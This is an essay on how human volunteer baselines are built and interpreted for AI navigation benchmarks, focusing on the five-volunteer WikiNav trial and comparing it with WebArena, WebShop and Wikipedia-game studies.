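# Human Volunteers as Baselines for AI Agents on Multi-Hop Navigation Tasks

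## What a navigation task is and why people are tested on it

In a multi-hop navigation task, a person or program has to find a page on a website by following links from page to page, without a search box. Computer scientists use these tasks to test programs that read text and decide what to do next. Wikipedia is the usual setting because it is large, its articles link heavily to one another, and anyone can download a copy. People have long played a version of the task for fun, racing from one article to another by clicking links. Researchers also test people on the task because a program's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

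*End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation* (Nogueira and Cho, 2016) introduced WikiNav, a collection of these problems built from the English Wikipedia. In one problem, the program receives a sentence about an unnamed "system" that the constitution of the Confederate States modeled on that of the United States, and it must find the article that contains the sentence. It starts on an index of Wikipedia's main topics and follows links to "Government", "Government by country", the government of the Confederate States, and finally an article on the Confederate electoral college. That article contains the sentence, so the program succeeds after four links. In another problem, the sentence is about how human mobility is surprisingly predictable, even though researchers model it as a random process. The program goes through applied mathematics and mathematical finance and ends on an article called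 "Stable process". Most of the pages it visits are related to the sentence, but none contains it, so the attempt scores zero.

A program of this kind, which reads the current page and chooses the next action, is called an *agent*. The *query* is the text that specifies what the agent should look for. The website is a *hyperlink graph*, in which each page is a node and each link is a one-way edge from the page that contains it to the page it opens. Direction matters because a page with no incoming links can't be reached by clicking. In *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026) built a graph of nearly seven million English Wikipedia articles and found that about 8% of them have outgoing links but no incoming ones. A *hop* is one move along a link, and a *trial* is one attempt at one problem.

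People and agents both navigate without a map. They see only the current page and its links, and have to guess at everything beyond, a condition known as *partial observability*. Tests differ in how much they show. A WikiNav agent can look at the text of each neighbouring page before it moves. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar game but showed them only the titles of the links, and at most fifty of them.

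The experimenter does have the map, so they can work out the *shortest-path length*, the fewest hops that connect a start page to a target. *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (West and Leskovec, 2012) describes a player who had to get from the article on the dik-dik, a small antelope, to the one on Albert Einstein. The player clicked on "Water", then "Electron", then "Atom", did not find the link they wanted, went back to "Electron", and reached Einstein through "Quantum mechanics". Without the detour to "Atom", this route takes four hops, but a route through "Water" and "Germany" takes only three. The player's first click brought them one hop closer to Einstein. The next two brought them no closer, although "Electron" would surely have seemed like progress to anyone thinking about physics.

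Most studies report a *success rate*, the share of trials that end at a correct target. In WikiNav, an agent scores 1 for stopping on a page that contains the query and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals its success rate. Many studies also count how many hops a successful navigator took beyond the shortest path. Navigators with similar success rates can differ in these extra hops. In the test by Hickey and colleagues, the best models reached their targets about as often as nine human players did but took more steps.

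### Three forms of the task

In Wikispeedia, the game that West and Leskovec studied, as in the Wiki Game and LLM-WikiRace, the player must reach a single page whose title they know, and the game ends when they arrive. Piccardi and West (2025), in *Navigating Knowledge*, a survey of how people read Wikipedia, count this as the great advantage of such games for research. When somebody browses Wikipedia at home, an observer cannot tell whether they found what they wanted, or whether they wanted anything in particular. The games vary in size. Wikispeedia uses a selection of about 4,000 articles, while the LLM-WikiRace graph has 549,232 pages and the one that Hickey and colleagues built is twelve times as large as that.

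In WikiNav, the navigator must find a page that contains a given text of one or a few sentences. It has to infer what sort of article the text could have come from, and more than one page may qualify. An agent must also declare that it has arrived, so it can reach the right page, fail to recognize it, and move on.

In the loosest form of the task, the navigator gets a question and browses until it has an answer. BrowseComp, a set of hard questions for web-searching agents, takes this form. So does its successor, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which has 335 questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old when the set was assembled. The navigator may use a search engine and start on any page, so there is no shortest path to compare its route with. Because only the answer counts, an agent that already knows it hardly needs to browse. One model got 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions right with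 all tools switched off and four attempts at each question. On a hyperlink graph, knowledge helps the navigator choose links, but the navigator still has to make the hops.

Nogueira and Cho also built a hybrid task from clues on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Each clue is a query, and the target is the Wikipedia article whose title answers it. The target is 5.8 hops from the start on average.

How well people do on one form of navigation task is weak evidence of how well they would do on another. Someone who can get from an article about an antelope to one about Einstein in four clicks has shown a good sense of how topics are related, but may not be able to find the one article that contains a particular sentence about electoral systems.

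### What a human score is for

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a specified group of people under specified conditions, used as a reference for an agent's score. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that handle both images and text, and found that 49 included a human baseline.

The most basic reason to test people on a task is to show how hard it is. Gemini 3.1, the strongest model that Ziomek and colleagues tested, finished 96% of the easy games in LLM-WikiRace and 29% of the hard ones, where the shortest path is seven or eight hops. The 29% may be a poor result, but it is hard to judge because there is no human figure for the hard games. People might finish 80% of them or 5%. The study's only human figures come from the public statistics of a daily Wikipedia game, whose players finished 98.5% of the time. The three models that Ziomek and colleagues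 ran on the same puzzles finished all of them. Those puzzles are easier than even the easy games in LLM-WikiRace, and Ziomek and colleagues call the comparison only a "coarse reference".

A baseline can also show that people are able to solve the task at all. On a hyperlink graph, a computer can check part of this by confirming that a path exists. Ziomek and colleagues kept only pages that can all reach one another, and Hickey and colleagues discarded every pair without a connecting route. But a path that exists may still be nearly impossible to find with only local information. One target in the latter study was the beetle *Gaurotes pictiventris*, whose article has two incoming links and a summary of a few lines. The language model GPT-4o reached it in 13 steps, but none of the simpler programs, which always take the link most similar in meaning to the target, reached it within 100 steps.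 Only a trial with people could show whether an ordinary player would.

Open questions have no graph to consult, so researchers have to rely more on human evidence. Agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on *LiveBrowseComp* than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both sets, which suggests that the new questions weren't harder. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore attributes the drop to the agents no longer being able to rely on memory. This is a good use of a human baseline, and it doesn't require deciding whether people or machines are better.

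Human scores attract the most attention when they are used as a threshold, so that an agent that passes the score is said to have reached or exceeded "human level". *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined such claims about language understanding and concluded that they lacked a proper basis, since many of the benchmarks had flaws that favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. It added that the same flaws also leave the claim that people are still ahead unsupported. "Human level" has no definite meaning unless researchers say which human population serves as the reference, as *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises.

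### Average, expert and best possible scores

Suppose a test has twenty navigation problems, all of them solvable. Ordinary people solve eight on average, and a woman who has played the Wiki Game every day for years solves fifteen. An agent that solves ten has beaten the average person, lost to the expert, and reached half the maximum score. A headline could fairly describe the result in any of these three ways.

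The best possible score on a navigation task can be worked out without human players. Nogueira and Cho note that an agent without limits could succeed at every WikiNav problem by searching *breadth-first*, which means visiting every page one hop from the start, then every page two hops away, and so on until it finds the query. They restrict how many links an agent may follow from each page to rule this out. For the length of a route, the best possible score is the shortest path. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (2025) treats shortest paths and human play as separate standards that often conflict, and the dik-dik game suggests why. West and Leskovec found that people tend to approach a target through a series of closely related topics. This is safer but usually not fastest, so an agent built to play like a person would give up some efficiency.

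On average, people do rather well at Wikispeedia. Excluding clicks that the player later undid, the median route was four hops, against a median of three for the shortest path; the means were 4.9 and 2.9. These figures cover only finished games, and players gave up on more than half of the games they started. West and Leskovec offered four puzzles more often than the rest, each with a shortest path of three hops, and collected between 216 and 376 routes for each. Route lengths varied widely even on the same puzzle, which they attributed partly to individual skill. Some players are therefore well above average, and researchers who want an expert's score need to seek them out.

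An early version of the WikiNav paper states that in many benchmarks the average human is "often the upper-bound of the performance", and presents WikiNav as an exception, where progress need not stop at human ability. The paper is right about WikiNav, but its claim about other benchmarks shows how easy it is to confuse average performance with the upper limit. Wherever people differ in skill, some perform above the average, so the average cannot be a limit even on human performance.

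### Why people are hard to measure on this task

Many tests of perception or common sense need no preparation and take a person only a few seconds, but Nogueira and Cho say that navigation is very difficult for anyone without special training. They argue that a navigator has to know how the site is organised, which can take months or years to learn, and needs broad general knowledge to connect the themes of a query with the topics on a page. Each trial also involves careful reading, which they call "a time-consuming and exhausting job". The average page in WikiNav runs to about 460 words. Their agent condenses a page into a single list of numbers and does not tire over repeated queries.

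People get little practice at navigation tasks in everyday life. Piccardi and West report that 78% of Wikipedia reading sessions, traced through the links readers click, consist of a single page. Someone who has used the site for twenty years may never have tried to get from one article to a distant one by following links.

The task may not be as hard as Nogueira and Cho suggest. Wikispeedia players had no map, yet the games they finished were typically within one click of the shortest possible path. Piccardi and West note that simple programs using basic features of the articles do about as well as people, and infer that playing well does not necessarily require background knowledge of the topic. But in Wikispeedia, players look for a named page among some 4,000 articles. WikiNav has more than five million pages and does not give navigators the title of their target, so both accounts could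 well be true for the version of the task they describe.

If practice matters as much as Nogueira and Cho believe, a newcomer's score partly reflects inexperience with the task. If the reading is as tiring as they say, a long session will lower scores on the later trials, while a short one yields few trials to average. Results also depend on who takes part, how much the query gives away, and the limits on time and moves. These limits can differ between humans and models. Hickey and colleagues, for example, gave human players ten minutes per game and models 100 steps. Players may also have different goals. *Milgram's experiment in the knowledge space* (2024) let participants choose between a race against the clock and a contest for the fewest clicks. Some players will give up, and the experimenter has to decide whether an abandoned trial counts as a failure. With only a handful of people,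 one unusually good or stubborn player can move the average by several points.

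## The WikiNav trial: five volunteers and two opposite conclusions

The human scores on WikiNav come from a single trial with five volunteers. Rodrigo Nogueira, then a doctoral student at New York University, and his adviser, Kyunghyun Cho, drew opposite conclusions from it within about three months. In the first version of their paper, released in February 2016, the volunteers did slightly better than the agents on the longest searches, and Nogueira and Cho conjectured that the agents were worse at planning. In May they released a revised version with larger agents, which scored far above the volunteers, and concluded that WikiNav was a good test for machines but not a way to compare machines with people.

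### How Nogueira and Cho built the task

Nogueira and Cho wrote WebNav, a program that turns a website into a set of navigation problems. They made WikiNav by running WebNav on a September 2015 copy of the English Wikipedia. They left out administrative pages, links to other websites, and sections such as references and bibliographies. According to nyu-dl's *WebNav*, the project's public code repository, they also removed tables and figures and kept only the first 300 links on each page.

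To make a problem, the program starts at the category page "Main topic classifications" and follows random links for a fixed number of steps. It then uses one or more sentences from the page it reaches as the query. It prioritizes sentences whose words are frequent on that page but rare elsewhere, because a query made of common words would do little to help a navigator find the page.

WikiNav has nine sets of problems, one for each combination of query length (1, 2 or 4 sentences) and hop limit (4, 8 or 16). The random walk from the start to the target is half as long as the hop limit, so it is two, four or eight links. A walk of eight links can double back, so some targets at hop limit 16 may have a shorter route. Nogueira and Cho say they restricted the distance only to save computation.

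Scoring is all or nothing, with no credit for stopping close to the target and no penalty for a long route. To rule out an exhaustive search, Nogueira and Cho let the navigator explore at most four links from any one page. Nogueira (2019) explains this edge limit in *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval*, a doctoral thesis that includes the WikiNav work. With a limit of one, a single wrong choice would lose the trial, while a higher limit lets the navigator try several links without being sure which is right.

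Two more rules prevent shortcuts. An agent's memory must be too small to hold the whole site, so that it can't build a map over many trials and consult it later. Every query must also come from a page at least two hops from the start, because an agent can read neighbouring pages before it moves and could otherwise see some targets without going anywhere.

### The agents

Nogueira and Cho called their agents NeuAgents. A NeuAgent represents each word as a *vector*, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, and represents a page as the average of its word vectors. The average preserves roughly what the page is about but loses the order of the words. A NeuAgent therefore can't check whether a page contains the query word for word, as a person can, and has to decide whether to stop from the general resemblance between the page and the query.

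At each step, a neural network combines the current page's vector with a vector for the query to produce a third vector, h. The agent chooses each link with probability proportional to exp(φ · h), where φ is the linked page's vector, so it favors pages whose vectors better match h. Stopping is one more option alongside the links, scored the same way with a vector learned during training.

The simplest NeuAgent uses only the current page and the query. In the others, which are *recurrent*, h also depends on its previous value, so pages the agent has already visited can influence its next choice. The small recurrent agent has one layer of 512 units, while the best agent in the May version has eight layers of 2,048 units. The best agent also uses *attention*, which lets it weight some words of the query more than others and change those weights as it navigates. For a query about the 1918 Kentucky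 Derby, a horse race, the route runs from sports to sports events, sports events by city, events in Louisville, the Derby, its past races, and the article on the 1918 race.

Nogueira and Cho trained the agents on example queries, each paired with one route to the target. They adjusted the network to assign a higher probability to each link on that route and to stopping at the end. To do this, they minimized the sum of −log p over the steps of the route, where p is the probability that the agent assigned to the correct choice. The training sets contained 6,000 examples at hop limit 4, a million at hop limit 8 and 12 million at hop limit 16.

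In testing, the agents used *beam search*, which follows several routes at once. At each step, an agent keeps the four most probable continuations of its current routes and permanently drops the rest. It can recover from a poor choice as long as a better route is still among the four.

### The human trial and its results

Nogueira and Cho asked five volunteers to try up to 20 queries, each four sentences long. They chose the longest queries because other volunteers in a pilot study had solved too few problems with shorter ones. They drew the queries at random from the test sets for the three hop limits and allowed the volunteers up to two hours. The volunteers could explore four links per page, like the agents, and could give up. Nogueira and Cho scored them by dividing the number of correct trials by the total number of queries presented.

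The table shows the success rates on four-sentence queries, in percent, from the May version.

| | Hop limit 4 | Hop limit 8 | Hop limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 14.5 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Small recurrent agent | 44.8 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Best agent | 46.8 | 34.2 | 28.2 |

The volunteers succeeded only about one time in seven even on the easiest problems, where the target was two links from the start and they had four sentences of its text. The best agent did better at every hop limit, and its lead in percentage points was largest at hop limit 4.

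The small recurrent agent was almost as good as the best one at hop limit 4, but at hop limit 16 its success rate fell to a twelfth of what it had been. The volunteers' rate fell only to about a third, so they did slightly better than the small agent at that limit, 5.0% to 3.6%, though there were too few of them to establish a gap that small. They also did better than the agent with no memory of earlier pages, which scored 2.9%. These two agents are the exceptions to Nogueira and Cho's statement in the May version that people "generally performed worse" than the agents.

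Making the agent larger helped only on the longer searches. A third recurrent agent had the same eight layers as the best one but no attention. It scored 39.5% at hop limit 4, which is worse than the small agent, and 21.9% at hop limit 16, about six times the small agent's score. Training data may partly explain this, since the larger agent had 12 million examples at hop limit 16 but only 6,000 at hop limit 4, which is very few for a network of its size. The volunteers' standing on the longest searches therefore depends heavily on which agent they are compared with.

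### February and May

Nogueira and Cho presented the February results only as a graph, without exact numbers. They tested two baseline agents, which may be the two small agents in the May table. Those also trail the volunteers at hop limit 16, but neither version confirms that they are the same agents. The February version includes four sample searches, among them the one that ends at the Confederate electoral college, and attributes them to an agent trained at hop limit 4. The thesis attributes the same four searches to an agent trained at hop limit 8. One of the hop limits may be a mistake, or the naming of the problem sets may have changed in between.

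The February argument started from the volunteers' small lead at hop limit 16. Targets there are furthest from the start, so a navigator has to choose several links before it can see whether they lead anywhere. Nogueira and Cho conjectured that the agents fell behind because they were worse at planning. Whether the lead supports that conjecture depends on what else makes a long search hard, but Nogueira and Cho clearly thought that comparing the agents with people could show what the agents lacked.

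By May, the best agent scored 28.2% at hop limit 16, while the volunteers scored 5.0%. The reasoning used in February would have implied that the volunteers were poor planners. Nogueira and Cho instead gave two reasons for the low human scores: the agents had trained on Wikipedia and the volunteers had not, and reading one article after another quickly exhausted the volunteers. They decided that the benchmark was good for measuring machine intelligence "but not for comparing it against human intelligence".

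Both reasons are plausible, but they also applied in February, when the volunteers had no more training and reading the articles was just as tiring. If these handicaps lowered the human scores, people's real advantage over the first agents was larger than the graph showed, and the February conjecture looks stronger than Nogueira and Cho made it. If the handicaps make the comparison worthless, it was already worthless in February. Neither reason explains why the same trial should be evidence about planning when people are slightly ahead but not when they are far behind.

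The May conclusion is the safer of the two. At hop limit 16, the agents had trained on 12 million problems, while Nogueira and Cho mention no practice for the volunteers. This difference alone could explain a gap between the two groups. The objection applies less to many newer agents. Ziomek and colleagues, for example, tested general language models on their Wikipedia game mostly without training them on it first, although the training data for such models usually includes a great deal of Wikipedia.

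### What reviewers and the later thesis made of it

Six reviewers read Nogueira and Cho's paper for NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. One thought it unsurprising that people did poorly, since following links in search of a sentence is not a natural way to use Wikipedia, and doubted that the comparison showed anything more than that "humans aren't good at exploring Wikipedia in this way". Another was not convinced that the task was a good test of planning. A third asked for the average number of steps each navigator took, which would have helped distinguish people who searched for a long time from those who gave up early.

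The conference published the paper in December 2016. Nogueira and Cho kept the May account of the human trial, with the same scores and conclusion, and did not add step counts.

Nogueira's thesis, three years later, repeats the trial's protocol and the volunteers' scores of 14.5%, 8.8% and 5.0%. One new agent used attention on the sections of each page as well as on the query. Nogueira then gave that agent a second round of training by *reinforcement learning*, in which it searched on its own and learned from whether it reached the target. An agent that learns only from examples of correct routes isn't trained to recover from a mistake, and the second round was meant to fix this. The retrained agent scored 49.8%, 36.1% and 30.9% at the three hop limits, against 46.8%, 34.2% and 28.2% for the best agent of 2016.

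The thesis again attributes the volunteers' low scores to lack of training and exhaustion, but drops the earlier suggestion that agents plan worse than people and the earlier claim that the benchmark is unsuitable for comparing the two. It brings back the early version's remark about progress beyond human ability, and offers the human scores to put the agents' performance in perspective. By then the purpose of the work had also changed to presenting the navigating agent as an alternative to a search engine. Nogueira argued for it mainly by comparing it with search engines on *Jeopardy!* clues, so the argument depended little on the five volunteers' scores.

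### What Nogueira and Cho did not report

Nogueira and Cho don't say how many trials took place at each hop limit, and even the maximum is unclear. "Up to 20" queries could mean 20 per person in total, which would allow 100 trials, or 20 per person at each hop limit, which would allow 300. If the scores are shares of whole trials, rounded to one decimal place, the 14.5% at hop limit 4 requires at least 55 trials (8 out of 55), 8.8% requires at least 34, and 5.0% at least 20. These minimums add up to 109, which is more than the 100 trials the first reading allows, so the 20 queries were probably for each hop limit.

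No number of trials between 84 and 100 gives 14.5% either, so on that reading the volunteers together saw at most 83 of the 100 possible queries at hop limit 4. Perhaps some of them ran out of time or chose to stop. This assumes that Nogueira and Cho pooled the trials, as their description suggests. If they instead averaged the five volunteers' success rates, the argument fails. One sentence in the paper would have settled the matter. Hickey and colleagues say openly that they did not test people under strict experimental conditions and relied on players to report their own success, but they do at least give the total number of games, 109.

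The paper also leaves out how often the volunteers gave up and how much of the two hours they used. It is unclear whether the two hours covered the whole trial or each hop limit separately. A volunteer could fail by stopping on the wrong page, running out of hops or time, or abandoning the query after a minute. The score counts these failures alike, even though they indicate different things about a person's ability to navigate.

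Nogueira and Cho also do not report separate scores for the five volunteers, so all five may have done about equally badly, or one may have solved most of the problems that anyone solved. Nor do they say how they found the volunteers. Graduate students from their own department would probably have known more about how Wikipedia organises its categories than people with no connection to the university, and might also have been more willing to keep going for two hours.

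It would matter a great deal whether the volunteers could search within a page. The query is copied from the target, so someone with a browser's search function can check a page by typing in a distinctive phrase. Someone without it has to read the page, which in WikiNav can be as long as 132,881 words, or skim it and risk missing the passage.

The paper doesn't describe what the volunteers saw on the screen. The agents worked with stripped-down pages that had 4.29 links on average. If the volunteers used the ordinary Wikipedia site instead, they probably had far more links to choose from. Hickey and colleagues report nearly 300 million links across more than six million articles in the current English edition, or over forty per article. Some of the articles would also have changed since September 2015, and the volunteers couldn't have found a sentence that an editor had deleted. The paper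 also doesn't specify whether the volunteers could look at neighbouring pages before choosing a link, as the agents could, or whether opening a page used up one of their four links.

The public repository contains the articles, the queries with their example routes, and two trained agents, but no records of the human trial. Both agents have four layers, while the best agent in the paper has eight, so repeating the comparison exactly would require retraining the eight-layer agent and finding new volunteers.

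## Who the participants are and how much practice they have had

Nogueira and Cho did not say how they found the WikiNav volunteers. This matters because people differ so much in navigation ability that a researcher can move a human baseline by tens of points by recruiting different people or giving them more practice. Students and colleagues are the easiest to recruit, but researchers can also hire participants online, use records from people who play navigation games for fun, or look for experts.

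### Students and colleagues

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena*, a set of working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site where programmers share code. They wrote 812 tasks for agents to do on these sites, such as finding when a customer last bought shampoo. Navigators can search and fill in forms as well as follow links, so WebArena tests a wider range of skills than WikiNav. For the human baseline, five computer science graduate students attempted 170 of the tasks. They succeeded at 78.24% and took an average of 110 seconds per task. The best agent in the study, which used GPT-4, succeeded at 14.41%.

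Computer science students have an advantage on some of these tasks. One task is to open the "merge requests" (proposed changes to a shared body of code) assigned to the navigator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an average user may not know the term and that people from other backgrounds might have scored differently.

The human baseline in *VisualWebArena* (2024), a related test in which agents also have to interpret images, comes from seven college students, who succeeded at 88.7% of 230 tasks. Several had helped write the tasks. None attempted a task they had written, so they could not remember the answer, but they still knew what kinds of things the tasks ask for, which someone seeing the test for the first time would not.

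In half of the failures, the students had misread the instruction or left something out, for example by giving only a customer's name when the task asked for a name and an email address. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites the 78% human success rate as evidence that many WebArena tasks "cannot be performed", but the students' mistakes don't support that conclusion. WebArena does include some deliberately impossible tasks, but a navigator gets credit for recognizing them, and the students recognized all of them.

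Agents have since caught up with the five students. In *cotomi Act*, Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) report that their agent succeeded at 80.4% of the tasks in the human trial, compared with the students' 78%, and at 75.7% of the full set. They count 179 tasks in the human trial, although the students' published percentages fit 170, with 133 successes. On 179 tasks, the agent's lead is about four tasks. The agent also received notes on how to format its answers. About 18 of the students' 37 failures came from misreadings and omissions, and similar notes might have prevented more than four of them. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a harder successor, the best agents succeed at 62.3% of tasks. The students' result can't be used to estimate how people would do on it, because the tasks are different.

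### An experiment with 397 hired players

Researchers who hire people online can reach a wider range of ages and backgrounds. Zhu, Yasseri and Kertész (2023), in *Individual differences in knowledge network navigation*, hired 445 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies. They recruited equal numbers of men and women and set quotas for ethnicity. They analysed data from 397 participants after excluding dropouts, people who failed an attention check, and faulty recordings.

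Each participant played nine games on the English Wikipedia. The start and target articles in each game were about famous people, such as Barack Obama and Vincent van Gogh, and were two or three hops apart. Zhu and colleagues chose famous people to reduce differences in what players already knew. In each game, players chose whether to try to reach the target within 150 seconds or within seven clicks. Everyone received £5 plus 50p for each win, up to a total of £9.50.

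Some players won every game and others won none. Based on the counts in the study's statistical tables, players won about 47% of the timed games and 54% of the click-limited ones. These figures leave out the game from Alexander the Great to Tim Burton, which Zhu and colleagues excluded because it was so much harder than the others.

Luck explains only a little of this spread. If everyone had an even chance of winning each of the remaining eight games, one or two players out of 397 would win all of them. But players who did well in some games also tended to do well in others. Zhu and colleagues measured this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic with a maximum of 1, and got 0.76. This suggests about three-quarters of the variation in players' total scores came from stable differences between them.

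People who had played the game before were 1.7 times as likely to win as people who had never played it or heard of it. Familiarity with Wikipedia and with the target page also helped. After controlling for this experience, Zhu and colleagues found that speaking a foreign language was the strongest predictor of success, with speakers having a 40% higher chance of winning. This doesn't show that learning a language makes anyone a better navigator, because people who speak a second language may differ in other ways that the survey didn't measure. Younger players did better than older ones, with a correlation of −0.30 between age and performance, while education and personality made no significant difference.

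Suppose a researcher recruits five graduate students from one university department. They are young, probably use Wikipedia often, and several may speak a second language. These traits are all associated with higher scores, so the group's average would probably overstate how well adults in general navigate. The students might also get similar scores because they are similar people, which would make the baseline look more reliable than it is.

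Picking five adults at random would avoid this bias, but the result would depend heavily on who was picked. If one adult in five has played the game before, there is a 33% chance that none of the five has, and a 26% chance that at least two have. Asking people about their backgrounds helps only a little. Zhu and colleagues asked about topics ranging from employment to computer games and accounted for the difficulty of each game, but their model left most of the variation in who won unexplained.

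Online games can supply data on far more people, but those people chose to play, and someone who visits a Wikipedia game every day presumably enjoys it and has had a lot of practice. The daily players in Ziomek and colleagues' comparison finished nearly all of their games, while the people hired on Prolific won about half of theirs, though on different puzzles and under different limits. *Milgram's experiment in the knowledge space*, a follow-up by Zhu and Kertész, notes that records from such games also lack information about the players, and that few people play the same pair of pages because the games usually assign pages at random.

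### How people improve during a trial

Players in the Prolific experiment got better at the timed games with practice. Each additional round multiplied their odds of winning by about 1.11. At that rate, a player with a 37% chance of winning the first game would have a 47% chance in the fifth and a 57% chance in the ninth. A researcher who stopped after three timed games would therefore get a noticeably lower baseline than one who ran nine with the same people. In the click-limited games, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

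The follow-up had 802 participants, some of whom were probably also in the first study. It looked only at games that players won. In timed games, winners finished routes of a given length about one second faster with each round. In click-limited games, winners did not use fewer clicks in later rounds.

Most likely, people learned to use the game's screen and skim articles more quickly, but did not learn to choose better links. Another possible explanation is that the people who improved differed from the others in more than the kind of limit they faced, because players chose between the two challenges and men were more likely to choose the race. Nine games are too few to test Nogueira and Cho's view that learning how a site is organised can take months or years.

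### Average and expert workers in WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. The navigator receives a request, such as one for white blackout shades of a certain size, and has to search the shop, compare products, choose the right options and buy one. The score measures how well the purchase matches the request, and the attempt counts as a success only if the match is complete.

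Yao and colleagues hired workers for their human baseline through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. To qualify, a worker had to average more than 75 points out of 100 on five examples. Thirteen qualified, and Yao and colleagues called the best seven "experts". Eight of the thirteen, including five experts, took part in the final test.

The table compares their results with those of several agents. The figures for the workers and the 2022 agent are from Yao and colleagues, and the other three rows are from *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

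| | Success rate (%) | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, before training | 4.4 | 22.5 |
| Lowest-scoring worker | 10.0 | 45.8 |
| Highest-scoring agent in 2022 | 28.7 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training on WebShop | 35.9 | 42.5 |
| All eight workers | 50.0 | 75.5 |
| Expert workers | 59.6 | 82.1 |
| Best worker | 69.5 | 87.4 |
| Small language model, after training | 75.9 | 86.3 |

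The 50% figure that Yao and colleagues call the performance of the "average human" is the average of people who had already passed a test, so it excludes anyone who did badly on the first five examples. If the eight workers did equal numbers of tasks, the three who weren't experts succeeded about a third of the time.

The "experts" were workers who had scored well on this particular task, not professional buyers or people with years of experience. If Yao and colleagues ranked them on the same attempts that they used for the final scores, the experts' average is somewhat too high, because some workers would have ranked high partly by luck.

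Much of the difference between strong and weak workers seems to have come from patience. The weaker ones often searched once and bought the first product that looked relevant, even when it lacked the right options, while the experts searched again. Yao and colleagues paid 70 cents for each completed attempt, which may have encouraged people to finish quickly, whereas Zhu and colleagues paid a bonus for winning. Readers often cannot check what behavior the pay rewarded. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) examined papers from two major AI conferences and found that only about a quarter of those with human participants reported paying them.

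The experts also fell short of the best possible score. Yao and colleagues took the experts' final search for each task and gave the results to a program that had the scoring rules and could try every product and option. The program succeeded 87.8% of the time. So in many of the tasks that the experts failed, a suitable product was already among their search results.

The trained model in the last row now has a higher success rate than the best worker, but its average score is about a point lower. It has clearly overtaken the experts as a group, who are the usual human reference for WebShop.

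### The difference in training

Before training, the small model in the table did worse than the lowest-scoring worker. Fan and colleagues then trained it in the shop for 150 rounds, each with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 19,200 attempts in total. After each attempt, the model learned from whether it had succeeded and from a second model's judgment of which steps had helped. By the end of training it scored above the experts, while the human baseline had stayed the same. The thirteen workers recorded just over 1,600 attempts in total, or about 120 each.

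The difference was much larger in WikiNav, where the volunteers apparently had no practice and the agents for the longest searches trained on 12 million example routes. A person studying one route a minute without sleeping would need almost 23 years to cover that many. The test problems used the same copy of Wikipedia as the training examples, so the agents could directly use what they had learned about where its links lead.

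People have the advantage of what they learned before the trial. Someone who has heard of the Kentucky Derby can guess which topics are likely to lead to it, while the WikiNav agents had to learn such connections in training. Language models have narrowed this advantage because they learn a great deal about the world from text before attempting a navigation task.

An agent can also improve without further training of its model. *HarnessX* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the instructions and software around a language model. The model had been repeating searches and paging through results without buying anything. The experiment added rules for searching more efficiently and deciding sooner, along with warnings when the model began to repeat itself. Its performance on WebShop rose from 60% to a peak of 76%. A human participant could receive similar advice, and a comparison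 is hard to interpret if only the agent gets it.

### Should participants train first?

Training makes sense if the researcher wants to know what people are capable of. When a participant fails because they don't know how to go back a page, the researcher learns little about how well people navigate. The Prolific players' progress in timed games suggests that even a short warm-up could remove some of these failures. Training also makes the comparison fairer when an agent has practised on the same site, and lets researchers find out who is willing to make an effort.

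There are also good reasons to leave participants untrained. A novice baseline instead measures how an agent compares with someone new to the site, which a company would want to know if it planned to offer the agent to first-time visitors. Novices are also a natural comparison for a general language model that has had no training on the site, because participants who had practised for a week would have an advantage that the model lacked.

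It is unclear how much training people would need for a fair comparison. Nobody can give a person 12 million examples, and matching that number would not make the comparison fair, because people learn far more from each example than these agents do. A long training programme also changes who takes part, because people who find the task tedious will leave. Those who remain may be unusually patient.

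I think nearly every trial should include a short warm-up, because no interesting question depends on whether people can work the buttons.

Training participants on the site itself is worthwhile mainly when the agent was also trained on it, or when the researcher wants to make a claim about the limits of human ability.

### Representative adults or experts

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with people on ten broad mental abilities, one of which includes planning. They recommend recruiting a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. The broad sample is meant to capture the full range of human ability. They set the educational minimum because many real-world tasks depend on knowledge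 that people usually acquire through formal education.

People and AI systems would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The researchers would calculate what percentage of the human sample each system outperformed. Burnell and colleagues note that even a good sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so a score at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny.

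This would be much better than using five students. A percentile is also more informative than an average, because it shows where the agent stands among people who differ widely. A large sample need not be expensive. Payments to participants in the Prolific experiment came to roughly £3,000, excluding the website's fees.

That experiment is close to what Burnell and colleagues have in mind, but its sample wasn't representative. About 17% of participants were Asian American, well above their share of the population, and Asian Americans did better than average in the timed games. A sample that matched the population would probably have had a slightly different success rate. Age and languages predicted success but education did not, which gives some reason to doubt that the educational minimum matters much for this task.

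The proposal has a larger weakness when a task depends on practice or specialist knowledge. Many adults with a high-school education have never seen a merge request, so an agent could reach a high percentile on the programming tasks in WebArena and still be worse than any working programmer. An agent that outperformed 99% of a representative sample at the Wikipedia game would have beaten mostly people who had rarely or never played it. Giving everyone the same instructions does not solve this, because a few lines of instruction help a person much less than thousands of practice attempts help an agent.

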